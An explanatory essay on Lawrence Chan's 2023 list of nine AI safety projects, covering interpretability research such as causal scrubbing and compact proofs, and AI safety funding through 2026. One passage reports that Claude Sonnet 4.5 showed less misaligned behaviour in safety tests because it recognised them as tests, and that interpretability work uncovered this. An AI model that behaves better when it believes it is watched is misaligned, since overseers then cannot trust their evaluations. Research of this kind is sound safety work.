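# Lawrence Chan's "What I would do if I wasn't at ARC Evals"

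## What is the post, and how did Chan choose the nine projects?

In September 2023 Lawrence Chan, a researcher who worked on testing AI models for dangerous capabilities, published the blog post *What I would do if I wasn’t at ARC Evals*. It lists nine projects he would have considered taking on if he had not had that job, all in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from doing catastrophic harm. One is a technical research goal, ambitious mechanistic interpretability, which means understanding most of what the most capable AI models do by working up from their low-level components. The other eight have more to do with how a research field runs, and include finishing papers, raising money, giving it out, recruiting professors and mentoring beginners.

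AI safety was a small field in 2023. Much of its money and many of its recruits came through effective altruism, a movement of people who try to use evidence and reason to do as much good as they can. Chan was an insider writing for other insiders, and he assumed they knew the movement's institutions.

According to METR's *Lawrence Chan*, a staff biography, he earned degrees in computer science and business at the University of Pennsylvania, where he also researched how to use machine learning to help forecasters. He then began a PhD at the University of California, Berkeley, under Anca Dragan and Stuart Russell. At Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, he worked on adversarial training (training a model on inputs that people chose to make it fail) and on the interpretability of neural networks. He was at ARC Evals by January 2023, according to MATS's *Lawrence Chan*, a profile at a mentoring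 programme for safety researchers. He also had some experience of grantmaking when he wrote about it, from a part-time role as a guest manager at the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which makes small grants to independent researchers.

ARC Evals was the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Paul Christiano ran. Beth Barnes led the team, which later became an independent organisation and took the name METR. An early METR project page lists safety standards for AI companies among the things the team was exploring, in the hope that they would make it harder for a company to press on casually with a dangerous model. By September 2023, Chan's job was to work on such standards. ARC Evals was promoting one form of them, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in which a developer commits in advance to stronger protections as its models become more dangerous. Chan was "reasonably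 sure" that his work there was among the most useful things he could do with his life, and the post lists projects he was giving up to do it.

Chan published the post on 5 September 2023 on LessWrong, a discussion forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009 for people who want to reason better. LessWrong later became one of the main places where AI safety researchers publish informal work. The post also appeared on the Alignment Forum, a more technical site for safety researchers that the LessWrong team runs, and a day later on the Effective Altruism Forum.

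Chan said he spent about eight hours writing and editing the post, putting speed before care. For each project, he had thought for at least a few hours and talked to a few people he trusted, but he had not investigated much further, and he expected to be wrong about many material facts. He made little claim to novelty and did not speak for any of his employers. He wrote the list for people with skills like his own, not to choose his own next job, so it includes little about personal fit.

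Several of the people Chan thanks for comments knew the subject first-hand. One was Ajeya Cotra, whom he later names as the only person then evaluating technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, the field's largest philanthropic funder. Because she saw a draft, he is less likely to be plainly wrong about this, though she didn't necessarily agree with the conclusions he drew from it.

### The nine projects

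Chan sorted the projects into technical research, grantmaking and community building. The technical ones are:

1. Ambitious mechanistic interpretability: work on the obstacles to a thorough, bottom-up understanding of the most capable models.
2. Papers: take research that is half done and promising, and get it into the shape of a proper paper.
3. Concrete projects and research agendas: write down well-defined problems that newcomers to a subfield can start on.

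Under grantmaking come:

4. Open Philanthropy's bottleneck: help the largest funder evaluate more grants, ideally by going to work there.
5. Everyone else's bottleneck: find new money for the smaller funders, by donating, fundraising or winning over a neighbouring foundation.
6. The Long-Term Future Fund: run it, since its chair planned to step down that October.

And under community building:

7. Senior recruits: bring established academics and research engineers into the field.
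8. Mentorship: help young researchers get from a first research placement to a full-time job.
9. Blog posts: write up his own ideas, or other people's.

For each project, Chan makes a short case, then adds a paragraph on "how you can work on it" and another on "core uncertainties". For the paper-writing project, Chan advises finding a mid-stage project with promising preliminary results and writing it up, which probably takes some experience of academic publishing. The uncertainties are whether the problem will go away by itself as researchers get more practice, and whether writing takes time away from research.

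The practical advice ranges from filling in a form (for the LTFF post) to creating a new alignment project that could absorb large sums of money. Some of it is meant to discourage people who aren't ready. Chan thought that too many newcomers wrote research agendas for areas they barely knew, and he guessed that the minimum preparation was one project at the level of a conference paper and an academic review of a related area. He also advised against approaching senior academics without academic credentials and some seniority.

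Several of the uncertainties Chan lists would leave a project with little point if they were resolved the wrong way. Ambitious interpretability may be impossible. Open Philanthropy may have been withholding money on purpose, in which case more staff would not have led it to give more. The most capable young researchers may have been doing fine without further help. He doesn't settle any of these three doubts.

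### The five beliefs behind the choice

Before listing the projects, Chan sets out five beliefs that guided his selection. He links only some of these beliefs to specific projects, so some of the matches below are interpretations of his reasons.

Chan begins with his belief that AI safety is one of the most important problems to work on. This explains why all nine projects are about AI safety, but not why he chose these nine over other AI safety projects.

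Chan also believed that technical research was crucial but not the only work that counted, and that people who did good work in governance, grantmaking and community building deserved more credit than they got. This belief allowed him to include six projects outside technical research among the nine. His unfinished drafts included an essay on important jobs other than technical AI research and on how the community could stop discouraging people from taking them.

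Chan also put a high discount rate on safety funding: he thought a dollar spent in 2023 would do considerably more good than one spent some years later. He expected governments and new donors to arrive and existing funders to lose influence. He thought early work would prepare the way for later work, and he expected very capable AI fairly soon. The two projects on funding bottlenecks depend most on this belief, because a funder that gives slowly does little harm if a dollar does as much good later.

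Chan's fourth belief was that the field was fragile. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX had collapsed in November 2022, ending a large source of donations to effective altruist causes. Chan wanted the field to withstand the next shock better, with new organisations, credentials that outsiders could recognise, broader outreach and new grantmakers independent of the old ones. This supports building up funders other than Open Philanthropy and keeping the LTFF alive. It also gives some support to recruiting senior academics, who bring recognised credentials.

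Last, he thought insecure careers were distorting people's choices. A junior researcher who does not know who will pay them next year has good reason to join an existing lab instead of trying an ambitious new direction, and Chan admitted that he had often worried about his own prospects. In a footnote he added that, whatever the results, it is wrong to persuade many people to drop out or change careers by promising them support and then withdraw it. The mentorship project and the case for the LTFF, which he called the primary source of small grants for independent researchers, follow most directly from this concern about insecurity.

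The five beliefs explain the grantmaking and community-building projects much better than the technical ones. They give no reason to prefer interpretability to other research. Chan favoured it because he separately judged that success would help with many parts of the safety problem and that there was "a decent chance" of it. But he wrote that if he went back to technical research, he would probably still spend at least two weeks first working out what was most worth doing, and he might well join OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, where managers would have a say in his projects. Writing blog posts is the project least connected to the beliefs, and Chan concedes that he wanted to do it mainly because he enjoys it.

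Chan called the list unsorted and incomplete, and did not estimate how much good the projects would do relative to one another. But technical research was his most likely path if he left ARC Evals. He thought extending the mentorship pipeline was "quite unlikely" to be what he was best at, and he was not sure it was worth doing at all.

The most noticeable gap in the list is governance. Chan names it first among the kinds of non-technical work that deserve more credit, but he offers no project in law, policy or government. This may be partly because his own job involves safety standards for AI companies, which are a form of governance, and the list is deliberately limited to work outside that job. But standards work at one nonprofit is a small part of AI policy, and advice on the rest could have helped readers with Chan's skills.

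### How readers received it

Readers liked the post. On 10 June 2025, it had 220 points and 10 comments on GreaterWrong, an alternative way of browsing LessWrong. That was the highest score among the posts listed around it, which date from 2 to 6 September 2023; the next highest was 178. On the Effective Altruism Forum, it had 130 points and four comments as of 27 August 2026, including an automatic summary.

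According to LessWrong's user guide, a vote from someone whose own writing has earned many points counts for more than a newcomer's, so a post's score is usually higher than its number of voters. An upvote is supposed to mean that the voter wants to see more posts like this one, even if they disagree with much of it.

A LessWrong moderator also curated the post, giving two reasons: the concrete range of ideas came from someone with "a fair amount of context", and each idea conveyed some of the background thinking behind it. The moderators curate about three posts a week that they find especially well written, insightful, instructive or otherwise important, and email them to subscribers, who numbered more than 30,000 by January 2025. Curation brings a post many more readers, but it doesn't mean that anyone has checked the facts, and Chan had warned that some of his were probably wrong.

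On the Effective Altruism Forum, Vaidehi Agarwalla thanked Chan for describing the field's gaps as someone who did technical work, since such descriptions more often come from full-time field builders. I agree that this made the list unusual, because much of it concerns recruitment and funding, and Chan had run into these problems as a researcher. Another commenter, Gavin, responded to the paper-writing project. He said that Arb, a research consultancy, had recently done a write-up and conference submission for the researcher Alex Turner and was willing to do the same for others, so at least one of the nine services was already available. The LessWrong comments discussed details such as why so few people at Open Philanthropy were judging technical grants and how to compare two different explanations of the same neural network.

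In March 2024, Lizka's *Posts from 2023 you thought were valuable (and underrated)* reported which posts Effective Altruism Forum users had marked as "most valuable" when looking back at the year. Three people had marked Chan's post, the minimum for inclusion in a list of 30 posts, where it ranked 22nd. Lizka ranked the list by dividing each post's number of marks by its points raised to the power 1.5, to find posts that a few readers valued highly but the general vote had overlooked. Lizka warned that few people had taken part and that they had probably not been very careful.

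LessWrong's annual Review is a more serious exercise, in which users look back each December at posts from the previous calendar year and try to decide which have lasted. The vote on 2023, for example, began in late 2024. A post needs two positive votes to get past nomination and at least one written review to reach the final ballot. Voters can then give it a score as high as 9, which LessWrong describes as "a crucial piece of intellectual progress". A vote of strength *n* uses *n*(*n* + 1)/2 points, so a 1 uses 1 point and a 9 uses 45. Each voter has 500 points, enough to give the top score to only eleven posts. The site then multiplies each vote according to the voter's standing.

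Chan's post ranked 121st in LessWrong's *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* (entry 120 in a table that starts at 0). That is well outside the 50 posts the site displays as the best of the year, but still respectable. Users wrote 6,264 posts in 2023 and nominated 662, of which 209 ended with both a review and a positive vote total. Chan's highest-ranked post that year, entry 13 in the table, was a long critique of a theory about natural abstractions.

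The 408 voters were judging lasting intellectual value, so the list was at a disadvantage because it included short-lived details, such as a fund that was about to lose its chair the next month. The vote did not measure whether Chan had found the right bottlenecks or whether anyone had started working on them. The post's only written review, which is on Chan's Alignment Forum profile, *Lawrence Chan*, appears to be his own. In it he reports that other people found the post valuable as an example of someone thinking through their career options, and that writing it helped him think through his own. He left ARC Evals about a month and a half after publishing the post.

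## What is ambitious mechanistic interpretability, and is it achievable?

After leaving ARC Evals, Chan worked for a while on the first project on his list, ambitious mechanistic interpretability. Training sets the numbers inside a neural network automatically, so the people who build one don't know in advance how it arrives at its answers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out by studying the network's parts. Those who pursue the ambitious version aim to use this approach to explain most of what the most capable models do.

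Nobody has achieved ambitious mechanistic interpretability. In late 2025, researchers still hoped to one day fully explain GPT-1, a language model from 2018. Google DeepMind and Anthropic both used to pursue the ambitious goal, but have moved much of their effort to more modest ones.

Chan thought a high degree of understanding could improve safety by letting people detect a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims, or draw out a model's knowledge. With a very high degree, they might be able to learn from a model's internals without letting it act in the world. He cited earlier writing that distinguished "fundamental" from "applied" interpretability. In an unfinished draft, he set out why Ryan Greenblatt, who had worked with him at Redwood Research, thought people should do ambitious interpretability and avoid narrower work, a view Chan broadly shared.

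In late 2023, other safety researchers similarly argued that mechanistic interpretability would have to achieve very ambitious goals to be useful. Methods that take less work already give a rough idea of what a model does, and a partial explanation could miss a dangerous tendency. Much of the later dispute is about whether this argument is right.

Chan named four obstacles that he might work on. Researchers lacked a proper language for explanations, good measures of an explanation's quality, and agreement on which units of a network to study. They also needed much better explanations of much more realistic behaviour.

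### A language for explanations

Chan thought that researchers stated and tested their explanations in fairly ad hoc ways. He found both existing formal languages, causal abstraction and causal scrubbing, unsatisfactory, though he had helped invent the latter at Redwood.

To use causal scrubbing, a researcher writes the explanation as a second, simpler computation and states which parts of the model correspond to which of its steps. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, give the example of a model that receives three numbers. Suppose the explanation is that part A checks whether the first number is above 3, part B does the same for the second number, and part D checks whether either answer was yes. The third number and a further part, C, supposedly make no difference. The test then goes like this:

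1. Run the model on one input, such as 5, 6, 7.
2. Pick another input that gives the same answer at A, such as 8, 0, 4, where the first number is again above 3. Replace A's activation (the value it passes on) with its activation on this second input. If the explanation is right, the two mean the same thing.
3. Replace the activation of C with its activation on any input at all, since C supposedly doesn't matter.
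4. Make as many of these swaps as the explanation allows, working back from the output. Repeat this over many inputs and measure how well the scrubbed model performs.

If the explanation is right, performance should hardly change. Researchers had often tested explanations by setting activations to zero or to their average, which can put a model into a state it never reaches in normal use. Causal scrubbing uses only activations from real inputs.

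Geiger (2025) has since extended causal abstraction to cover causal scrubbing, circuit analysis and several other methods. Researchers can now state quite different kinds of explanation in a common language, but they still need a way to decide which explanation is better.

### Measuring the quality of an explanation

The usual score for causal scrubbing is the percentage of loss recovered. Loss measures how wrong a model's predictions are, so lower is better. The baseline is the loss after shuffling the correct answers, so that the model's outputs no longer have anything to do with them. The formula is:

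loss recovered = (baseline loss − scrubbed loss) / (baseline loss − original loss)

If the baseline loss is 4, the original model's loss is 2 and the scrubbed model's loss is 3, the explanation recovers (4 − 3) / (4 − 2), or 50%. This doesn't mean the researcher understands half the model. The appendix *Causal scrubbing* warns that the number isn't very meaningful as a fraction, and that it can fall below zero or rise above 100%. The method's inventors use it to compare explanations.

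Chan complained that one of the field's best-known explanations recovered only about 50%. It describes how GPT-2 small, an early language model, performs a task called indirect object identification. If a sentence mentions John and Mary and then has John giving a drink to someone, the model continues with "Mary". Researchers had traced this behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads, which move information between words.

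Chan's figure probably comes from a test by Alexandre Variengien, one of the people who found the circuit. Variengien measured how much more strongly the model favoured the right name over the wrong one, rather than measuring loss. The scrubbed model kept 50% of this margin in one version of the test and 22% in a stricter one. The original researchers had reported 87%, using a less strict test that replaced everything outside the circuit with average activations. The new results were very noisy, with a standard deviation larger than the mean. Variengien concluded that the explanation was worse than one would expect from the 87% result, though not bad enough to cast serious doubt on the original claims. Many other paths through the model also mattered, and nobody had a short description of them.

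Even a perfect score would not have made it a good explanation. A table of the model's output for every input matches the model exactly without explaining how the model works. A researcher could also declare that every part of the model matters, which permits almost no swaps and guarantees a high score. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a bad explanation can pass their test. Chan therefore asked whether any measure based only on inputs and outputs could be enough, and wanted people to look for cases where such measures fail.

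Researchers have since built better tests, though a 2025 review of the field's open problems still had a section on validating methods with benchmarks. *MIB* (2025) is a benchmark for comparing methods on shared tasks, including indirect object identification. It has a private test set, so researchers can't tune their methods to the answers.

A harder test of an explanation is whether it helps predict something new. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had AI agents predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than agents that only read the transcript. This result is discouraging for the tools, but the test is the sort Chan was asking for, because an explanation can't pass it just by matching outputs researchers have already seen.

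### The right units, and more realistic behaviour

Chan also wanted to know whether the basic units of a network are single neurons, clusters of neurons or combinations of them. Networks can represent more features than they have neurons, which researchers call superposition. One neuron may then respond to several unrelated things, which makes single neurons an awkward choice of unit. Chan thought people would need to settle this question before they could automate interpretability work. Researchers can use causal scrubbing to test a proposed set of units, but not to find one.

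Sparse autoencoders became a leading candidate for finding the right units. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, in the hope that each feature means one thing. According to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the company's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on them. The rewritten activations never quite matched the originals, and the team saw no sign that the error would go away. The team had also expected classifiers built on these features to work better on new kinds of data, but they mostly didn't. The features did help researchers discover things they weren't looking for, such as representations of which people and places a model can recall facts about. But sparse autoencoders haven't settled what the right units are.

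Much of the work on the last obstacle tried to extend explanations to larger models while sticking to simple, algorithmic tasks. Chan thought it was more important to explain behaviour more completely and to study more complex tasks.

A commenter on LessWrong had run into similar problems in practice. Two researchers had interpreted a one-layer model, the commenter had then interpreted it differently, and there was no good way to compare the accounts. Other work suggested that similar knowledge can be spread throughout a network, so it was unclear whether to remove components one at a time or several together. The commenter also didn't know how to divide time between models with one or two layers and models with more than 16. Chan replied that he had no good answer, but guessed that the quality of explanations mattered more than model size.

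### What Chan's own research found

Chan's main follow-up project was *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), for which Chan led the writing. The team held explanations of very small models to a very strict standard by trying to use them to prove that a model reaches a certain accuracy. If people really understand how a model works, they should be able to prove this without checking every input. A better explanation should therefore allow a shorter proof, or a guarantee closer to the model's true accuracy.

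Gross and colleagues trained 151 tiny models to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the models were right 99.92% of the time. They attended more to larger numbers (about 3.4 times as much for each increase of 1) and copied the number that got the most attention. The researchers then wrote 102 proof strategies that relied to different degrees on this explanation of how the models work.

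The simplest strategy doesn't use the explanation and runs the model on all 16.8 million inputs. A shorter one uses the model's structure to show that if it is right on certain sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the longer list. The shortest ones replace parts of the model with simple approximations and assume that whatever the approximations leave out hurts the model's performance as much as possible.

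| Proof strategy | Use of the explanation | Operations needed | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every input | None | About 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check the simpler sequences | A little | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Approximate parts of the model | All of it | About 2 million | 70.2% |

The first reduction cuts the number of operations in the proof by a factor of about four million and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. Cutting the proof by another factor of 16 lowers the guarantee by a further 25 points. For proofs of similar length, the guarantee tended to be better when the explanation fitted the model more closely, so the guarantee can be used to grade the explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a framework for judging work in the field, treats compact proofs as a way to assess the accuracy and simplicity of any mechanistic explanation.

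Noise stopped the researchers from shortening the proof further. The part of the model that directs attention multiplies several matrices together. Approximating the product left only a small error. But when they approximated each matrix separately, which would have made the proof even shorter, they couldn't explain why the small errors didn't add up. They had to assume the worst combination, which gave an error bound orders of magnitude larger than the real error and made the guarantee useless. This happened in a model with one layer, and errors have many more chances to build up in a large model.

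Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, human-readable reason why such errors stay small. They cite Chan's other main project from this period, a mathematical study with Kaarel Hänni and others of how networks can compute with more features than they have neurons (computation in superposition). The study includes results on error correction in networks with random, untrained weights. If errors can stay small even when training did nothing to reduce them, there may be no mechanism to describe. This is a serious problem for worst-case proofs, but less serious for explanations that only need to hold in typical cases, which Gross and colleagues suggest as a next step. They also say their proofs gave them no qualitatively new insight into the models.

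Chan later wrote that his 2023 ideas about interpretability "weren't that great", although he still found the resulting projects interesting. He also regretted the name "ambitious mech interp" and that his list had become the main reference for it. He would have preferred a more neutral term, such as "rigorous model internals", explained in a separate post.

### The dispute over ambition

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up complete reverse-engineering in favour of pragmatic interpretability, which means choosing a specific safety problem and measuring progress on a task that stands in for it. The team's leader is Neel Nanda, whose teaching materials Chan had credited with making the field popular. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for a podcast, summarised him as thinking that the most ambitious vision is "probably dead".

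The team was disappointed with the progress of ambitious work, including its own. Most existing methods worked poorly on the behaviour that now mattered most, such as long chains of reasoning and models acting as agents. When a researcher disables one component of a network, others may also compensate, which makes it hard to tell what the first one did. The team no longer trusted measures like loss recovered, because nobody knew how small the error had to be for an explanation to be useful. The team's acknowledgements list Chan among the people who had made some of these points earlier.

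The team's main example is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing safety tests had dropped to 0%, but only because the model had become much better at recognising tests. By comparing a single pair of prompts, Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the model's activations that corresponded to recognising tests. When they subtracted it, misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this method.

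This is good evidence against the claim that interpretability must achieve very ambitious goals to be useful. The researchers understood little of what was happening inside the model and still repaired a test that had stopped working. But they already knew what they were looking for, and a partial method may do much worse against a problem nobody has thought of. Google DeepMind also notes how hard it is to verify that a change in behaviour comes from removing test awareness and isn't a side effect of the intervention.

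Leo Gao, a researcher on OpenAI's interpretability team, defended the ambitious goal in a personal post. Gao compared partial methods to debugging by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a proper debugger, which exposes wrong assumptions the programmer didn't know about. Gao also argued that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to know when it will stop working, which matters because future systems may be very different from today's.

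Gao's evidence was OpenAI's work on sparse circuits. The indirect-object circuit had over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or more than 1,500 channels in total. The new circuits explained behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and they passed a slightly stricter test. This is real progress on the quality of explanations, but the comparison overstates it, because OpenAI trained new models specifically to be easy to interpret, while the older circuit came from an ordinary one. Gao expects that the method can be extended to existing models, but also says that full understanding may be impossible and that every current technique still scores zero on the strictest available measures.

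One commenter questioned whether the goal made sense, arguing that full human understanding is impossible because no human can hold all the detail in a large model. A weaker goal is for a person to be able to answer any particular question about the model, given enough time. The commenter argued that being certain of an answer would still require all the detail, because the person would have to rule out hidden structure anywhere else in the model. If the goal is only to get much more reliable answers than pragmatic methods give, the commenter saw no reason to call the work "ambitious". The commenter still liked most of the research under that label and wanted it to continue.

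I think the objection succeeds against the goal of full understanding but is weaker against Chan's definition, which requires understanding only most of what a model does. The remaining disagreement is largely about time. Google DeepMind wants its work to be useful within about ten years and especially values results within two to five. Another commenter under Gao's post would call a research direction promising if it could produce results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of AI labour.

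Anthropic's interpretability team has also shifted towards shorter-term work. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey wrote that the team had historically focused on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, but now gave more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who only read the output may miss more, which makes it more urgent to look inside models. But Lindsey wants to use what researchers find there to monitor models and investigate specific incidents, and neither requires a complete explanation.

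## Was AI safety short of money or of people to give it out?

Three of Chan's nine projects are about paying for AI safety research. Chan thought Open Philanthropy had money but too few people to evaluate grants, while the smaller funders connected to effective altruism had more good applications than they could fund. Later events largely support this view, but Open Philanthropy also had reasons for giving slowly that more staff would not have removed.

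In September 2023, Chan guessed that Open Philanthropy gave $100–150 million a year to longtermist causes, which aim to protect the long-term future and include AI safety, and that perhaps $50 million of this went to technical safety research. He thought this was a small amount for a funder with an endowment of maybe $10 billion. By his estimates, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which gives away Jaan Tallinn's money, gave about $20 million a year, and the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) gave $5–10 million. Manifund, a new platform for public grantmaking, had about $1.9 million.

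Chan qualified these numbers in footnotes. Open Philanthropy listed about $68 million in longtermist grants for 2023 in its public database, including $28 million for AI risk and $32 million for community building, but it also made large grants that it didn't publish. The SFF had given about $21 million in the first half of 2023, after $13 million in all of 2022, so its yearly rate was hard to estimate. Chan noted that ARC Evals and FAR AI, another research nonprofit, had found it fairly easy to raise money elsewhere that year, so established organisations may have been less short of money than the small funders.

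His guess for technical safety was probably too high. In *New roles on my team* (2023), Ajeya Cotra put Open Philanthropy's technical grants at about $25 million in 2022 and a similar amount in 2023 by mid-October.

### The case for spending sooner

Chan argued for spending sooner because he expected new funders to arrive, early work to help later work, and very capable AI to come fairly soon. In 2023, interest in AI safety had surged and funding hadn't kept up, so existing funders could pay for work that nobody else would support. An organisation that started then could also build up experienced staff by the time larger sums arrived.

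Chan gave no figure for his discount rate, but a hypothetical example shows how much it could matter. Suppose a funder's investments grow by 7% a year and it discounts the good a dollar does by 30% a year. After three years, each dollar has grown to 1.07³, or about $1.23, but a dollar spent then does 1/1.3³, or about 46%, as much good as one spent today. Saving the money therefore does about 56% as much good as spending it at once. With a discount rate of 5%, saving it would do about 6% more good.

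Someone who favors saving money for later could agree that new donors are coming, but would more likely doubt that early work is so valuable, because researchers may not yet know what is worth doing and better AI models may make later experiments more informative. Longer timelines would strengthen the case for saving by leaving more time to learn before spending.

The history of Open Philanthropy, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, gives each side some support. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), the funder concluded in early 2025 that more capable models had made safety experiments more practical, and that the field was now short of funding and talent rather than useful research paradigms. This implies that the field had previously been short of good research to fund, as a defender of saving would expect. But the same letter describes a $250,000 grant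 in 2019 to a student side project that became MATS, which now trains around 100 people at a time. The grant is a good example of early money making later work possible, though the funder chose it from among its successes.

### More grantmakers for Open Philanthropy

Besides joining Open Philanthropy, someone could help it design a programme to give out more money without losing much quality, though Chan thought this would probably take a few months of working together. A request for proposals (a public call for applications on a given subject) would not be enough, because someone would still have to judge the applications. Chan said he had no job offer from Open Philanthropy.

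One LessWrong commenter called it "really bizarre" that only one person was evaluating technical grants when Open Philanthropy employed several researchers who studied AI. The commenter suspected there were reasons outsiders couldn't see, and that the problem would be hard to fix without understanding them. Chan wondered whether Open Philanthropy was saving money on purpose or had different beliefs about how quickly AI would advance. He also didn't know how broad, fast grantmaking compared with a more careful and targeted approach.

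Six weeks later, Open Philanthropy's staff answered some of these questions in Cotra, Hazell and colleagues' *AMA* (2023), a public question session. Luke Muehlhauser, who led the AI governance team, said that the original alignment grantmakers had left for more direct work and had been hard to replace because technical people usually preferred to do research. Muehlhauser had also delayed hiring for the governance team while its strategy was changing, to avoid recruiting people into jobs that might disappear, but in hindsight considered the delay a mistake.

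Cotra moved from research to grantmaking only in late 2022, and was soon working full-time on grants connected to the collapse of FTX. By October 2023, she still hadn't had time to open an application form or get to know academics who might work on safety. She thought that with more staff, technical giving could easily double.

This is strong evidence of a staff shortage, but Cotra also reported that Open Philanthropy gave considerably less to technical safety in the years before 2022, even though it had more staff working on it then. Her team didn't yet know which technical projects it most wanted to see, or even how to tell whether an interpretability technique was promising. More staff could have helped answer these questions, but they would not have immediately produced good research to fund.

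### What happened when Open Philanthropy expanded

Open Philanthropy soon tried both hiring and calls for proposals. Max Nadeau joined Cotra's team in October 2023, and the next month Open Philanthropy published two requests for proposals, which Chan publicised on the Alignment Forum. One asked for benchmarks that measure how well AI agents perform consequential real-world tasks. It closed in July 2024 after leading to $25 million in grants, about as much as all of Open Philanthropy's technical grants in 2022. The other, on the real-world effects of language models, led to $2 million in grants. A very small team could evidently give out a lot of money through a well-chosen call, though it still had to evaluate the proposals.

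The expansion in 2025 was much larger. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* offered about $40 million over five months for work in 21 areas. Applicants began with only 300 words, and the funder aimed to reply within two weeks. Open Philanthropy's technical safety giving rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, spread over more than 200 grants. Mendel, a member of the grantmaking team, reports in *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* (2025) that the team's headcount and grants both roughly tripled in a year. The team thought each dollar did about as much good as before.

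Giving rose along with staff, which suggests but doesn't prove that the extra staff caused the increase. Open Philanthropy also simplified its approvals and found that better AI models had made more research worth funding. Mendel gives more direct evidence of the hiring problem. When he received his offer, the funder had no other candidate left for the role, and a year later the team still had only three people investigating grants.

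In March 2026, Coefficient Giving warned that its AI giving might not rise dramatically that year. A few months later, its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reported that the funder was on track to commit over $1 billion to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2026, up from $351 million in 2025. It had been hiring, but it had also shortened investigations, required fewer approvals and started making much larger grants, including $160 million for a new alignment organisation called Resolution. Its earlier procedures were probably a large part of what had limited its giving. Its reasons for hurrying were similar to Chan's. Powerful AI might arrive soon, and organisations needed time to grow before a possible wave of new donations.

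Coefficient Giving still described itself as capacity constrained. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser (2026) warned that hiring one fewer grantmaker usually meant leaving millions of dollars unspent for another year. The blogger Scott Alexander doubted this. He had sometimes evaluated grants for the SFF, which hires people for a month or two to distribute millions of dollars. He could name five organisations that could each use another $10 million well, and if the SFF's method worked, he didn't see why Coefficient Giving couldn't use it too.

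Muehlhauser replied that some organisations wanted money from other funders, and that a grant could do good and still fall below Coefficient Giving's standard. The new staff would also spend much of their time working out what the field lacked and finding people to found new organisations, which takes far longer than judging applications. This explains why money could sit unspent while good organisations wanted more of it. But it also means the shortage of staff depended partly on how selective the funder chose to be, which Chan had been unsure about.

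### Money for everyone else

Chan suggested finding money outside Open Philanthropy, for example by starting a new fund or by persuading Schmidt Futures, a foundation that had already supported academics working on safety, to give more. Apart from the shortage, Chan thought it was unhealthy for one organisation to fund most AI safety research.

Chan was unsure how looking for new donors compared with helping Open Philanthropy, how much philanthropic money was available, and how useful a grantmaker would be without the field's core beliefs. He also thought the problem might resolve itself as interest in AI safety grew. This last doubt is in some tension with his case for spending sooner, because the more confident someone is that new donors will arrive, the less they need to spend years looking for them. Fundraising would then be useful mainly for getting the money earlier or making it more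 independent.

The LTFF needed money and a new chair. Its chair, Asya Bergal, had joined Open Philanthropy's staff and was stepping down to help separate the two funders. Chan thought a well-run LTFF could give away $10 million a year, and that its failure would be very bad for the field. He hadn't been offered the role, and didn't know how the fund should operate or whether anyone could raise large sums for it in the long run. He also worried that its parent organisation, Effective Ventures, might limit what it could do.

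EA Funds' *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now* reported that the LTFF wanted about $2.7 million for the next six months but expected only $720,000 in donations. In October 2023, *The Long-Term Future Fund is looking for a full-time fund chair* (Linch, calebp and abergal) advertised a salary of $120,000–240,000. It also described problems that money alone wouldn't solve. All the fund managers were part-time, the median applicant waited 28 days for a response, and the managers disagreed about how much to focus on AI. The LTFF lacked both money and capacity, so Chan's division between funders short of one and funders short of the other was too simple.

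The fund seems never to have found a permanent chair. In December 2025, a commenter under the advertisement inferred from the fund's website that it hadn't hired one, and asked whether it had really granted only $750,000 that year. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 guide for applicants and donors, puts the LTFF's giving at about $3 million but notes that the fund hadn't published a payout report for a long time. Both figures are well below Chan's $5–10 million.

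The LTFF's managers closed it in August 2026, with about $3.7 million left to distribute. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026), one of them explains that other funders now made many similar grants and that the managers had more valuable things to do. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which by then legally housed the fund, also made unusual grants slow and risky, much as Chan had feared. The manager doubted that evaluators' limited time was the main obstacle to spending billions of dollars well, and thought it mattered more to notice promising ideas that others had overlooked.

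EA Funds replaced the LTFF with the *Transformative AI Fund*, which typically makes grants of $10,000–150,000. The LTFF's closure doesn't show what would have happened if it had failed in 2023, when independent researchers had fewer alternatives.

### The main funders in 2025 and 2026

By 2026, far more money was available than when Chan wrote. The estimates for 2025 and 2026 below come from the *AI safety funder bulletin*. Some money may appear twice, because funders also give through one another.

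| Funder | Chan's 2023 estimate | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy / Coefficient Giving | $100–150 million, all longtermist causes | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | Not listed | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | Not listed | $0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | Not listed | $30 million | $100 million |
| SFF | $20 million | $35 million | $30 million |
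| Schmidt Sciences | Not listed | $10 million | $20 million |
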